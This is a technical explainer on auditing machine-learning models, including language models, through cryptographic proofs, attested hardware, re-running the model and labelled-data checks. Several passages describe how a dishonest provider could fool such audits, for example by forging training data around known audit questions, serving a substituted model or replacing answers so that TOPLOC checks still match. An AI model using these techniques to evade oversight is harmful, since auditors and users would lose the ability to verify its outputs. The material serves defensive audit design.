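The simplest statement a provider can prove is that the model behind c produces a given output for a given input. A provider can also prove a figure for a whole dataset. Luck and colleagues reviewed nine systems for auditing a model while keeping it secret. Four certify accuracy, including one that Zhang and colleagues designed for decision trees. Three certify group fairness, which compares outcomes between groups, as the demographic parity gap does. FairProof certifies individual fairness, meaning that the model treats similar people alike. The remaining system certifies differential privacy, a limit on how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data.

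A provider can also prove how it trained its model. Confidential-PROFITT lets it show that it built a decision tree or random forest with a particular fairness-aware algorithm. This proof doesn't cover the model's later use, so the provider must also prove that each answer came from that model. Of the nine systems, seven certify the model once, and only FairProof and OATH (by Franzese and colleagues) keep checking after it is deployed.

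### OATH: proofs about real customers' decisions

Franzese and colleagues designed OATH so that customers don't have to wait for a proof. The provider and the auditor deal with the proofs later, and only for a sample of the answers. For the lender, OATH has three phases.

1. **Certification.** The lender trains its model in any way it likes. The model gives each applicant a score, and the lender sets a separate approval threshold for each group so as to narrow the gap between them. It commits to the model, the thresholds and a calibration dataset. For every applicant in the dataset, it proves that the committed model and thresholds give the decision it claims. It also counts applicants and approvals in each group inside the proof, and proves that the gap is within the tolerance. It doesn't have to prove how it trained the model or found the thresholds, which would cost far more.
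2. **Answering.** The customer and the lender exchange the signed question and answer described in the previous section, and the customer sends the auditor the hash that commits both sides to the exchange. The auditor doesn't have to be online, because customers can post their hashes on a web server for her to collect later.
3. **Audit.** The lender commits to its records of all the questions and answers and proves that the gap across them is within the tolerance. The auditor then draws ν records at random from each group. For each one, the lender proves that the committed model gives the recorded answer, and that the record has the same hash as the one the customer sent.

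Re-running the model inside the proof detects a lender that used a different model to serve customers, and comparing the hashes detects one that rewrote its records before the audit. Customers do not take part in this phase.

The auditor has to draw equally from both groups without seeing which customers are in which. She sends the lender a random ordering for each group, and the lender proves that it applied both correctly. She learns each group's size but little else.

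The guarantee follows from the same counting argument as the minimum number of altered answers. To shift the measured gap by ε, the lender has to alter a share p_A of group A's records and a share p_B of group B's, with p_A + p_B at least ε. At least one of these shares must be ε/2 or more. All ν draws from that group miss the altered records with probability at most (1 − ε/2)^ν, so the auditor catches the lender with probability of at least

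1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν.

Franzese and colleagues suggest 3,800 draws from each group. With that many, a lender that hides 0.01 of its gap has about a 5-in-a-billion chance of escaping detection, and one that hides 0.0025 has a 0.9% chance. (At one point they give the 5-in-a-billion figure for 1,000 draws per group, but their formula gives 0.7% for that number.) The required number of draws doesn't depend on how many customers the lender has. Unlike with a canary, the auditor needs no outside evidence of the honest answer, because the lender has to prove what the committed model outputs. She can therefore run thousands of checks.

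Franzese and colleagues timed OATH on a laptop, using a logistic regression model. Certification took between 10 and 157 seconds, depending on the dataset, and the audit took about 83 minutes, most of it spent matching records to hashes. The proofs take about 0.005 seconds per question when spread over a million questions from customers.

The average proving time per question is higher for larger models. For ResNet-101, an image classifier with 42.5 million parameters, Franzese and colleagues estimate 9.7 seconds per question, averaged over a million questions. The total is about 112 days of computation, because the provider has to prove nearly 18,000 individual answers at 535 seconds each. The provider could divide this work among many machines. The estimate is based on another system's published speed, not on an actual audit of that size.

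OATH also depends on conditions that no proof can establish. Franzese and colleagues assume that the lender doesn't collude with the auditor or customers, that it doesn't invent customers, and that applicants give true information about themselves. Every record must also state the applicant's group, which a lender may not know.

The table compares OATH with other systems, using the figures that Franzese and colleagues report. "Later work" is the provider's remaining computation divided by the number of questions.

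| System | Model | What the provider proves | Customer's wait | Later work per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential-PROFITT | Random forest | Fair training | Needs a separate proof for each answer | 0.0005 s |
| FairProof | Neural network, 130 parameters | Individual fairness of each answer | 236 s | 80 s |
| Mystique | ResNet-101, 42.5 million parameters | Each answer came from the committed model | 535 s | None |
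| OATH | Neural network, 130 parameters | Group fairness across customers' answers | 0.23 s | 0.006 s |
| OATH (estimate) | ResNet-101, 42.5 million parameters | Group fairness across customers' answers | 0.23 s | 9.7 s |

A FairProof or Mystique user gets a guarantee about her own answer, whereas OATH guarantees only that the provider altered few answers overall. OATH works with any model that produces a score and turns it into a yes or no. It could cover a large language model that screens job applicants, but not one that writes free text. The provider would still need a way to prove that each sampled answer came from the committed model.

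### What proofs cost for large language models

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and normally makes a full pass through its network for each new one. The most widely cited proving times come from zkLLM, a system published in 2024. It took 803 seconds to prove one pass of Llama-2-13B, which has 13 billion parameters, and 986 seconds to generate commitments. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) repeats an estimate by Ong and colleagues that an answer of 2,000 tokens would therefore need about 18 days of proving and 23 days of committing.

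That estimate is much too high for an audit. As *zkLLMPoT* (2026) points out, a provider commits to its weights once and can reuse the commitment in later audits. It also doesn't need a new proof for every token, because it can run the finished text through the model in a single pass and prove that pass. *Sable* (2026) puts zkLLM's proving time at 30.2 trillionths of a second per parameter per token, or 0.4 seconds per token for this model. The 803 seconds cover about 2,000 tokens, so the proof takes minutes rather than weeks.

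Newer systems are faster. *Sable* reports proving times of 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter per token for Qwen2.5-32B, which has about 32 billion parameters, or around 0.02 seconds per token. Part of the improvement comes from a faster graphics processor. *Sable*'s proofs are also not yet zero-knowledge, so they could reveal something about the weights. FlashProve keeps the weights secret and achieves a similar 0.56 trillionths of a second on a larger model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares the published systems and finds that proving takes about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token, with reported slowdowns of 10 to 1,000 times. Checking a proof takes between milliseconds and seconds. Anchuri and colleagues give the example of a zkLLM proof for Llama-2-7B, which is 183 kilobytes and takes 2.4 seconds to check.

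These figures depend heavily on the hardware and the software settings. zkGPT took 21.8 seconds on 16 processor cores to produce a proof for GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 104 seconds for the same model with a different system on 32 processor threads, for a text of only 16 tokens. When *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* re-ran the current public version of zkLLM, the proof took about 1.9 times as long as the published figure. A provider should therefore time a system on its own model before making promises to an auditor.

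Even so, proving the answers in an audit now looks practical, at least for mid-sized models. If an auditor asks 1,000 questions and each exchange runs to 500 tokens, the provider needs just under three hours on one machine at 0.02 seconds per token, or about five days at 0.9 seconds per token. Proving every answer to every user would multiply the cost of the whole service, but a provider could instead prove a random sample of users' answers, chosen by a public draw like the one described in the previous section. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, still describes these proof systems as early-stage infrastructure, not a drop-in replacement for ordinary high-volume serving.

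Proofs of correct training are further from use at this scale. *zkLLMPoT* covers models of up to 13 billion parameters, but its timings are sums of separate operations measured on synthetic data, and nobody ran the complete proof for a real training run.

### Proving only part of the computation

A provider can save work by proving only the parts of a computation that the auditor picks at random. Large language models consist of dozens of layers, each passing its results to the next. *NanoZK* (2026) gives each layer its own proof, about 7 kilobytes long for a model the size of GPT-2, and links the layers through hashes of the results that pass between them, so several machines can prove different layers at once. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the provider first commits to the computation and then proves only a sample of the layers. Its largest test, on the 70-billion-parameter version of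 Llama 2, was run only once.

Proving only some of a model's layers weakens the guarantee for any one answer. A provider that runs a different model throughout will probably fail at whichever layer the auditor picks, but a provider can change an answer by falsifying only one layer. If the model has 80 layers and the provider has to prove 8 of them, a single false layer goes undetected nine times out of ten. The auditor would need to sample 29 answers altered this way for a 95% chance of catching at least one. If she also always checked the last layer, the provider would falsify a different one.

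Anchuri and colleagues do without the proofs. The provider commits to the output of every neuron. The auditor picks one neuron in the final layer, asks for its value and the values that feed into it, and recomputes it with the committed weights. She then picks one of the neurons that fed into it and repeats the check, layer by layer, until she reaches her question. Checking unconnected neurons at random would work less well, because two models given the same question often differ noticeably only in their late layers. A complete path also ties the answer to the question she asked.

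The provider's extra work falls from minutes to milliseconds. In tests on image classifiers and Llama-2-7B, the method reliably distinguished models that behave very differently, and several attempts to forge the intermediate values failed. But Anchuri and colleagues establish their formal guarantee only against a provider that substitutes a substantially different model. They have only experimental evidence against arbitrary cheating, and a cleverer forger might defeat the method. A provider that falsifies a single yes-or-no answer is closer to this harder case. Each check also reveals some of the model's internal values.

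### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment replaces the mathematical proof with a statement signed by the processor. The processor keeps a program and its data in a protected area that the machine's other software can't read or change. Before she relies on it, the auditor asks for an attestation:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in each processor and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
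2. The provider loads the model and the software that runs it into the protected area. The processor computes a hash of what it has loaded.
3. The auditor sends a fresh random number, so that the provider can't reuse an old report.
4. The program in the protected area generates its own pair of keys. The processor signs a report containing the hash, the auditor's random number and the program's public key.
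5. The auditor checks the signature and the manufacturer's certificate, and compares the hash with the one she expects.
6. She encrypts her questions with the program's public key, and the program signs its answers with its private key.

The hash in the report is useful only if someone the auditor trusts has read the software's source code, built the software from it and obtained the same hash. The hash must also cover the weights, or the software must check them against the provider's commitment when it loads them. Otherwise the report would confirm that an approved program had run, but not which model it ran.

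An environment of this kind can also hide the auditor's test questions from the provider and the model's weights from the auditor. Each side supplies its part, and an agreed program runs the test and releases only the signed score. This protects the audit from altered answers, but it doesn't show which model users get. To show that, the provider has to serve users from an environment running the same model, and someone has to check that environment's reports too. The commercial services mentioned in the previous section already offer this.

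The processor runs the model as usual, with some extra work for encryption. This makes the method practical today even for very large language models, whose answers would take a lot of computation to prove. But the auditor has to trust the manufacturer, its internal software and its handling of the keys, and also that nobody has tampered with the machine.

That last condition is a problem in an audit because the provider may own the machine and has a motive to tamper with it. Researchers with physical access to servers have extracted secrets from such environments, including signing keys. A provider that obtained a key could sign a valid report for a model it had never run. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the attestation offered with the H100, a widely used AI chip, isn't meant to protect against sophisticated physical attacks.

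Attestation is still useful despite these attacks, because they require expertise and hands-on access, and a provider caught carrying one out could hardly call it an accident. But when the machine is in the provider's own building, the auditor has to trust the provider not to open it. An auditor can reduce this risk by requiring the machine to be in an independent data centre and by checking some of the answers another way.

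### Why the same model gives different answers

The most direct check is to run the committed model again on the same question. If a loan model is simple and uses no random numbers, a second run should give the same decision. Large language models rarely repeat an answer exactly, even when the provider is honest.

The main reason is that rounding makes the result of an addition depend on its order. Suppose a machine keeps four digits. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000.4, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. A graphics processor adds millions of numbers in an order that depends on its design, its software and how many other users' questions it is handling. Some models also send each token to only some of their parts, and other users' questions can affect which parts it reaches.

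These differences are tiny, but they can change which token a model chooses when two are almost equally likely. Every later token depends on that choice, so the two texts can diverge completely. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which researchers asked the large model Qwen-3-235B the same question 1,000 times. Random sampling was off, so the model always chose its most likely token, yet it gave 80 different answers. Special software can remove this variation when both runs use the same type of hardware. Otherwise, the auditor has to decide how much disagreement to accept.

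The auditor can feed the provider's finished answer through her copy of the model and check, at each position, whether the model would have chosen that token after the text before it. Small differences then don't build up, because one different choice doesn't affect the positions after it. She can also process all the positions at once, which is often three to five times as fast as generating a new answer.

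### Setting the tolerance

TOPLOC, a method by Ong and colleagues, compares values from inside the model. After every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values in the last layer, compresses them to 258 bytes, and sends them to the checker. The method uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. The checker computes the same values on her own machine and compares first their exponents, which set the scale of floating-point numbers, and then their digits.

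To find a reasonable tolerance, they first ran unaltered models on different processors and with different software. At most 28 of the 128 exponents failed to match. When a hidden instruction made the model praise tacos in every answer, at least 67 exponents differed, and when they used a different model, at least 125 did. They set the limit at 38 mismatches, which correctly separated honest from dishonest runs in all their tests. The margin was much smaller for a model that stored its numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, a common way to save money, and they doubt that a checker could detect this change reliably unless her hardware and software matched the provider's.

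TOPLOC has a more serious weakness for audits. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider can write any text, run it through the committed model and send the resulting values. The values will match because the model did compute them for that text. A provider could therefore replace a harmful answer with a polite refusal and pass the check.

Their own method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of tokens. When a language model samples at random, it typically gives each possible token a raw score, adds a random number to it, and chooses the token with the highest total. If the checker knows the seed, she can reproduce the random numbers exactly. She then measures how far the provider's token falls short of the winner:

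gap = highest total − total of the token that the provider sent.

Suppose the auditor asks the model whether to interview a job candidate. The raw scores are 2.00 for "yes" and 2.10 for "no". The seed adds 0.50 to "yes" and 0.38 to "no", for totals of 2.50 and 2.48, so the answer should be "yes". If the provider sent "no", the gap is only 0.02, and rounding could explain it. If the raw score for "no" had been 0.10, the gap would be 2.02, and rounding would be an unlikely explanation.

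Karvonen and colleagues average these gaps over many tokens and compare the result with averages from honest runs on several types of hardware. They tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each configuration. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. The method separated a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Smaller changes, such as compressing only the model's working memory, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The standard score missed a slight increase in randomness on the largest model when the honest runs came from different types of hardware.

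The tolerance also depends on what the auditor counts as honest. For the largest model, one widely used software package produced gaps about as large as those from the compressed working memory, although nobody had intended to degrade anything. Karvonen and colleagues excluded the package from their honest baseline, but they leave users to decide whether it counts as honest. An auditor should settle such questions with the provider before the test, because otherwise the provider could dispute any failure.

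### Catching a changed verdict

Averages over thousands of tokens are useful when an auditor suspects that users get a cheaper model. They are less useful against a lender that changes 20 decisions out of 400, because each decision may be a single token, and one large gap among thousands of small ones barely moves the average. The auditor should also look for individual large gaps. Karvonen and colleagues found that scores which emphasise rare large deviations are better at finding occasional faults.

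A provider could respond by changing only decisions on which the model was nearly undecided, where the gap is within the tolerance. But honest rounding should not favour one group. If most of these changes narrowed the demographic parity gap, the auditor would have evidence of manipulation, even though rounding could explain each change on its own.

The checker needs the right seed, and the auditor should choose it so that the provider can't pick a convenient one. If a service doesn't let her set a seed, she can switch off random sampling and check whether the provider always chose the most likely token. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider could then run the full model for these requests and a worse one for everything else. They have not tested their method on services where a small model drafts text for a large one to check, which is a common way to save time.

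Re-running answers can also catch faults that have nothing to do with audits. Karvonen and colleagues report that some companies' versions of the model Kimi K2 matched a reference version only 61 to 72% of the time on a rough measure of how it used software tools. They also mention a bug at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that degraded answers for weeks before anyone found it. Checking costs little, since running a model typically costs a few dollars per million tokens and a small sample is enough to find systematic faults.

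### Who can hold the second copy

Anyone with suitable hardware can re-run a model whose weights are public. The weights of most leading commercial models are secret, so an outside auditor can't use recomputation unless the provider gives a copy to someone, such as a regulator or a laboratory that both sides trust. The provider then risks a leak, and the auditor has to rely on that party's report. That party could reduce the risk of a leak by running the copy in a trusted execution environment.

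Anchuri and colleagues describe a way to rely less on any one party. Two separate operators run the model, and if they give different answers, a referee compares their intermediate results halfway through the computation. If these agree, the dispute lies in the second half, and if not, in the first. The referee keeps halving the disputed part until a single step is left, which she can compute herself. For a computation of a million steps, this takes about 20 comparisons. She gets the right answer as long as one operator is honest, even if she doesn't know which. But if rounding makes two honest operators differ, she will find a step where neither cheated, so both must use software that gives identical results or agree on a tolerance beforehand.

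## Why the provider must commit before it sees the audit data

A provider can prove that every audit answer came from the model it committed to and still mislead the auditor, if it built that model to pass the audit. A lender that knows the 400 audit questions in advance can train a model that answers those 400 fairly and treats real applicants however the lender likes. It can then commit to this model, run it honestly and prove that every answer came from it. Luck and colleagues show how far a provider can take this, and they propose that the provider commit to its model before the auditor draws her data.

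### What a proof about known questions leaves out

A zero-knowledge proof of accuracy can establish that "the model behind commitment c answers at least 95% of these 1,000 questions correctly". The auditor wants to know how accurate the model will be on new questions. Accuracy on a sample is normally good evidence of this, because the model wasn't built to fit the sample. But a provider that knew the questions when it built the model could have fitted the model to them. The result would then be weak evidence of accuracy on other questions, even though the proof would still be valid for these 1,000.

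Providers often know the audit questions in advance. Many published certification schemes use public datasets for the audit. According to Luck and colleagues, a company that audits another company's model also typically shares its test data with the supplier, and nothing ensures that the supplier has finished the model by then.

The auditor can't solve this by demanding a proof of correct training. A provider can shape its training data around the known questions and then follow the prescribed training algorithm exactly, so the proof will be valid. Luck and colleagues call this data forging. Unlike in the better-known problem of data poisoning, where an outsider corrupts part of the provider's training data, the attacker here is the provider itself, which controls all the data. The auditor can see neither the data nor the model.

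### How far the audit and real use can diverge

Luck and colleagues tested data forging on six public datasets commonly used in fairness research, on subjects such as employment, credit and crime. They held back 30% of each dataset as fresh data, took 1,000 records as the audit set (500 for the small German Credit dataset) and trained on the rest. Most tests used decision trees, with results averaged over ten runs.

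| Model | Behaviour the provider wanted in use | Result on the audit set | Result on fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Wrong decisions | Over 99% accuracy | Under 30% accuracy |
| Decision tree | Unequal treatment of men and women | Demographic parity gap near 0 | Gap near 1 |
| Decision tree | Refusing nearly everyone | Accuracy near 100%, with a normal refusal rate | Accuracy about 60%, with nearly everyone refused |
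| Neural network | Wrong decisions | 88.82% accuracy | 69.83% accuracy |

The first two rows are deliberately extreme. A yes-or-no model that is right less than 30% of the time does worse than a coin toss, and a gap near 1 means the model approves almost everyone of one sex and almost nobody of the other. Users would soon notice either problem. The third row is closer to what a real provider might be tempted to do, because an insurer saves money by refusing claims. That model was right about 60% of the time only because about 60% of the cases in the data deserved a refusal.

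The evidence is strongest for decision trees, for which Luck and colleagues also have a mathematical proof. They tested fairness on only three of the six datasets. A variant of the method worked on XGBoost, a popular system that combines many trees, but they call this result and the neural network result preliminary. The neural network's 19-point difference is smaller but would still let a model with 70% accuracy pass an audit that requires 85%. Luck and colleagues did not test language models, which probably have the same problem because they can memorise a great deal, but nobody can infer its size from these experiments.

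Keeping part of the audit set secret may not be enough. Luck and colleagues report that forging still works when the provider knows only a small fraction of the questions. But they increased the provider's knowledge and the amount of deliberately wrong training data together, so the results don't show how much knowledge alone would be dangerous.

### Why statistical tests did not reveal the forgery

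An auditor could ask for evidence that the training data resembles her own data, and the provider could supply it with a zero-knowledge proof. Luck and colleagues tried two standard tests, Welch's t-test, which compares averages, and Levene's test, which compares spread. They set both to raise a false alarm on about 5% of honest datasets, and neither flagged any of the forged ones.

The forged data matched the audit data better than honest data did. For age, the t-test's measure of difference was more than 60 times as large for honest training data as for forged data. An auditor might therefore treat a very close match as a warning, but the provider can loosen the match, at some risk of failing the audit. Luck and colleagues prove that a provider can always pass the t-test, and that the same approach defeats a wide family of measures based on summary statistics. They think other tests are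 unlikely to do better but leave the question open.

### Which published schemes are vulnerable

Of the nine certification schemes that Luck and colleagues reviewed, six are at least partly vulnerable.

| Scheme | Data behind the certificate | Vulnerable to forging |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' decision-tree proofs, zkCNN, ezDPS | An audit set that may be public | Yes, if the provider sees it before committing |
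| Confidential-PROFITT, P2NIA | Data supplied by the provider | Yes |
| Confidential-DPproof | Training data chosen by the provider | Yes |
| Kang and colleagues' accuracy proofs | A test set revealed after the provider commits | No |
| FairProof, OATH | Questions from real users | No |

In the last two rows, the provider fixes its model before it can know which inputs the audit will use. In Kang and colleagues' protocol, the provider commits to its model, the customer commits to her test set, and both put down a deposit. The customer then reveals the test set, and the provider must prove the accuracy it claimed or lose its deposit. OATH is safe because it checks the model's decisions for real customers, but its initial certificate is vulnerable if the provider chooses the calibration dataset.

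Luck and colleagues don't claim to have broken the cryptography of the vulnerable schemes, which prove what they were designed to prove. Three of these schemes can be fixed just by requiring the provider to commit before it sees the audit data. Even the safe schemes certify results only for the inputs they check and don't establish how far those results extend to other inputs.

### Commit, draw, prove

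The remedy has three steps:

1. The provider commits to its finished model.
2. The auditor draws n cases at random from the population she cares about, finds the correct answer to each, and sends them to the provider.
3. The provider proves in zero knowledge that the committed model's error rate on these cases is within a pass mark.

A provider that sees the audit sample before committing to a model can find many bad models that look good on that sample. If it commits first, it can't search for one of those models, and a random sample is unlikely to make the committed model look much better than it is.

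Suppose that the auditor will tolerate an error rate of t and allows a margin d for bad luck in the draw, so that the pass mark is t + d. Let e be the model's true error rate across the whole population and ê its error rate on the sample. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how often the two differ by d or more:

P(|ê − e| ≥ d) ≤ 2exp(−2nd²).

This holds only if the cases are independent of each other and of the model, which is why the order of the steps matters. Two conclusions follow:

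- A good model, with e at most t, fails only if ê is above t + d. The sample must then be wrong by more than d.
- A bad model, with e above t + 2d, passes only if ê is at most t + d. The sample must again be wrong by more than d.

Each mistake therefore has probability at most 2exp(−2nd²). A model whose true error rate lies between t and t + 2d may pass or fail.

Luck and colleagues give two workable settings. With n = 10,000 and d = 0.02, the exponent 2nd² is 2 × 10,000 × 0.0004 = 8, and 2exp(−8) is about 0.0007. If the auditor tolerates 5% errors, the pass mark is 7%, and a model with a true error rate above 9% has less than one chance in a thousand of passing. Halving the margin d to 0.01 lowers that 9% limit to 7%, but it takes four times as much data (n = 40,000) to keep the exponent at 8 and the risk the same.

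The risk applies to each attempt, so a provider that submitted 100 bad models, each tested on a fresh sample, would have up to a 6.5% chance that at least one would pass. The auditor should limit the number of attempts or publish all the results, including failures.

### The same guarantee for demographic parity

To measure demographic parity, the auditor doesn't need to know the correct answers, but she needs more cases because she estimates two rates. If she passes models with a measured gap of at most t + 2d, a model that passes has a true gap of at most t + 4d. The error probability is at most 4exp(−2n_min d²), where n_min is the number of cases in the smaller group.

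The lender's audit, with 200 applications from each group and a tolerance of 0.05, is far too small to give a useful guarantee of this kind. To keep the error probability to 5%, d has to be about 0.105, so the auditor could conclude only that the true gap is below 0.47. The formula is conservative, but even an ordinary 95% margin of error would be about ±0.10, twice the tolerance. With 40,000 applications from each group and d = 0.01, the auditor could conclude that the true gap is below 0.09, with an error probability of about 0.001.

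### The price of fresh data

The provider sees the audit cases when it computes the proof, so the auditor can't use them again for the provider's next model. Each new version needs a new commitment and a new sample, and if the audit measures accuracy, somebody has to establish thousands of correct answers for that sample.

Help from the provider can reduce part of this work. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, count the cases the auditor collects separately from the cases she evaluates. Let g be the distance between the error rate that should pass and the one that should fail, which is 2d in the scheme above. They prove that, unless these rates are close to 0 or 1, the auditor needs a number of fresh cases proportional to 1/g², however much she interacts with the provider. But the provider can evaluate all the cases, and the auditor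 then needs to check only a number proportional to 1/g.

In the simplest version, the auditor spot-checks the provider's evaluations. If the provider has falsified 2% of 10,000 evaluations, 149 random checks have a 95% chance of exposing it. A smaller falsified share could go undetected, so the auditor would have to widen her margin slightly.

This works less well when the correct answer is a matter of judgement, such as whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. For such cases, Couteau and colleagues' method requires g to be more than twice the average disagreement between the provider's evaluators and the auditor's. If g is 0.04, the two groups must disagree on fewer than 2% of yes-or-no judgements, which is probably unrealistic for contested questions about safety.

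### When an auditor can reuse data

A public benchmark can't support this guarantee if the provider could have seen it before committing to a model. If the provider recorded a dated commitment in a public log, an auditor could use a benchmark published after that date, but only to audit the committed version of the model.

Couteau and colleagues extend the same idea to synthetic data. The parties first fix the model, the criteria and a program that generates test cases. They then run the program with a public random number that nobody could have predicted, such as a lottery result. Any number of auditors can use the resulting set to check that model. By their formula, testing 20 criteria instead of one takes only about 40% more cases at an error probability of 0.001. But the certificate covers only the synthetic cases, so if the program misrepresents real people, the results may not hold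 for them, especially for small groups.

An auditor could also reuse a test set that the provider never sees. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes an algorithm that lets researchers test many hypotheses on the same hidden data by limiting what they learn about it. This protection eventually runs out because, according to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of false hypotheses it can handle grows only with the square of the size of the hidden set.

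In the three-step scheme, the provider needs the cases to compute its proof, so hiding them from it requires another technique. Luck and colleagues suggest secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic technique that would let the two sides compute the result together without showing each other their data. They also suggest auditing real users' questions continuously, as OATH does. They leave comparing these options with collecting fresh data each time to later work.

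### Applying the order to large language models

*zkLLMPoT* applies the commit-first order to a finished language model, although its full title mentions a proof of training. The auditor chooses a measure and a range of acceptable scores, the provider commits to the weights, and the auditor then chooses the test texts. Finally, the provider proves the model's score on those texts. The measure could be how well the model predicts the texts, the difference between its scores on two groups of texts, or its performance on requests it should refuse.

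The estimated proving time for a 512-token text is 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. At 131 seconds each, 10,000 texts would take about 15 days on one graphics processor. The proof covers only the chosen texts, so the auditor still has to draw them at random and apply a statistical bound. Hoeffding's inequality works for any score between 0 and 1, including a refusal rate, but it doesn't apply directly to the standard measure of how well a model predicts text, because that score has no upper limit.

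Safety tests can need far fewer cases if the auditor accepts no failures. A model that complies with more than 1% of harmful requests has less than one chance in a thousand of refusing 688 random ones in a row. But a model that complies with only 0.1% of harmful requests would fail this test about half the time.

### Only the population sampled

The guarantee applies only to the population the auditor sampled. If she samples last year's applicants and the lender then moves into a new region, the result may not hold there. Random sampling also doesn't help if the provider has already doctored the list she draws from.

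An average error rate can also hide errors concentrated in a small group. Suppose that a model wrongly refuses every applicant from a town that supplies 5% of the applications, and decides all other cases correctly. Its true error rate is 5%, so it will almost certainly pass an audit that tolerates 5%. To rule this out, the auditor has to think to sample the town separately. For language models, even the population is hard to define, because users' requests vary widely and change over time. A sample of ordinary requests would reveal little about how the model responds to rare, carefully worded attempts to get harmful answers.

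### Why certificates of private training remain open to forgery

Confidential-DPproof certifies that a provider trained its model with differential privacy. The provider proves that it ran the training algorithm correctly, including adding the random noise that protects the records. But the algorithm sets the amount of noise as if each person contributes only one record. Someone whose details appear in several records gets less protection than the certificate states, even though the provider followed every step.

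Committing first doesn't prevent this. In an accuracy audit, the auditor replaces data the provider knew with data it didn't know. A certificate of private training concerns the training data itself, which the provider necessarily chooses, so the auditor has no audit set to replace. She could instead try to extract private information from the finished model, but such tests often take a lot of computation, and Luck and colleagues consider a practical pass mark harder to define for privacy than for accuracy or fairness.

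Other certificates based on training data have the same weakness. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) aims to certify that a model will perform well on new data without showing the auditor the training data. It relies on outside authentication, trusted sources or further proofs to establish that the training data is genuine.

Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign her record with her own key. The provider would then prove that every training record carries a different person's signature, which would rule out repeated records. This system would need a reliable way to give each person exactly one key. Luck and colleagues have not built it or shown that it would stop other kinds of forgery.

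## Judging answers against labelled data

Commitments, proofs and attested hardware all need the provider's cooperation. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that cryptographic audits have yet to be adopted because they intrude on the provider and restrict its choice of technology. An auditor who gets only answers from the provider can still check whether they are believable. For example, if she has 400 loan applications and knows which deserved approval, she can count the lender's mistakes. A lender that alters decisions to narrow the gap between two groups will usually turn some of its model's correct decisions into mistakes. If the answers contain more mistakes than a working lender could tolerate, they probably did not come from the model it uses.

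### Two tests for one set of answers

An auditor prior is the set of models that the auditor considers plausible for an honest provider, given what she knows of the task. She might build it from labelled data, from comparable models, from answers that she collected earlier without revealing herself, or from the declared type of model, which the next section covers. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues then put the answers through two tests:

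- Are they fair? The demographic parity gap must be within the tolerance.
- Are they plausible? A model in the auditor prior must be able to give them.

Plausible but unfair answers suggest an honest provider with a biased model, while fair but implausible answers suggest manipulation. The method assumes that the prior always contains the honest model and at least one fair model. If the prior contained no fair model, the auditor would know before asking anything that no provider could pass.

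In the labelled-data version, the prior contains every model whose error on the auditor's own dataset is below a threshold. The audit then has four steps:

1. The auditor collects cases from a source that the provider does not control. For each case, she records the person's group and the correct answer, which is the label.
2. She sends the provider the cases without the labels.
3. She computes the share of answers that disagree with the labels, and the gap between the groups.
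4. She passes the provider if the error is below the threshold and the gap is within the tolerance.

The last step, as Godinot writes it, subtracts one group's rate from the other's. A model with a large gap in the opposite direction would pass, so the auditor should use the absolute difference.

Unlike a canary, a label isn't evidence of what the honest model would answer. Honest models make mistakes, so a single mismatch doesn't prove manipulation, and the auditor has to judge the total number of mismatches. Suppose the lender's real model disagrees with 48 of the 400 labels, an error rate of 12%, and the auditor requires a rate below 15%, or fewer than 60 mistakes. To reduce its gap from 0.15 to 0.05, the lender has to alter 20 answers. If all 20 were correct before, the total rises to 68 mistakes and the lender fails.

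### A prior that the provider knows gives no protection

The lender would pass if it knew the labels. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that this holds for any auditor prior. The provider knows which answers count as fair, and if it also knows the prior, it knows which count as plausible. The proof assumes that some answers are both, so the provider can send those and pass both tests, whatever model its users get.

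The lender can find the answers easily. Suppose the labels approve 110 of the 200 applicants in group A and 94 of the 200 in group B, a gap of 0.08. The lender can copy the labels and change 6 of them to reduce the gap to 0.05. Its error rate is then 1.5%, far below its real model's. If that looks too low, it can add equal numbers of mistakes in both groups until the error rate looks ordinary.

An auditor therefore can't base her standard of plausibility on a public dataset, published models or the provider's own output. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues give the example of Shamsabadi and colleagues' detector for false explanations. It derives its prior from queries to the provider's model, so the provider knows the prior exactly.

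Keeping the labels secret may not be enough, because the provider sees the questions and can label them itself. Anyone can tell whether a person in a photograph is smiling, so a provider with a few days to answer could pay people to label the whole audit set. The auditor can make this harder by demanding the answers within minutes. The labels are easier to keep secret when auditing a loan model, since the lender can't easily find out whether a stranger repaid a debt to someone else.

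### The geometry of getting caught

A provider that doesn't know the labels can assume that the answers of its own model, which it trained on similar data, are plausible, and look for the set of fair answers nearest to them. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues work out how often this fails by treating a list of n answers as a point in n-dimensional space, with one dimension per question.

If 1 stands for yes and 0 for no, the squared distance between two lists is the number of answers on which they differ. The plausible lists therefore form a ball around the labels. With up to 60 mistakes allowed, its radius τ is √60, or about 7.7. The lists with a gap of exactly zero form a flat plane, because a zero gap is a single linear equation in the answers. The distance δ from the labels to this plane depends on how unequal the labels are:

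δ = gap in the labels / √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. With 200 applicants in each group and a gap of 0.08, δ is 0.8.

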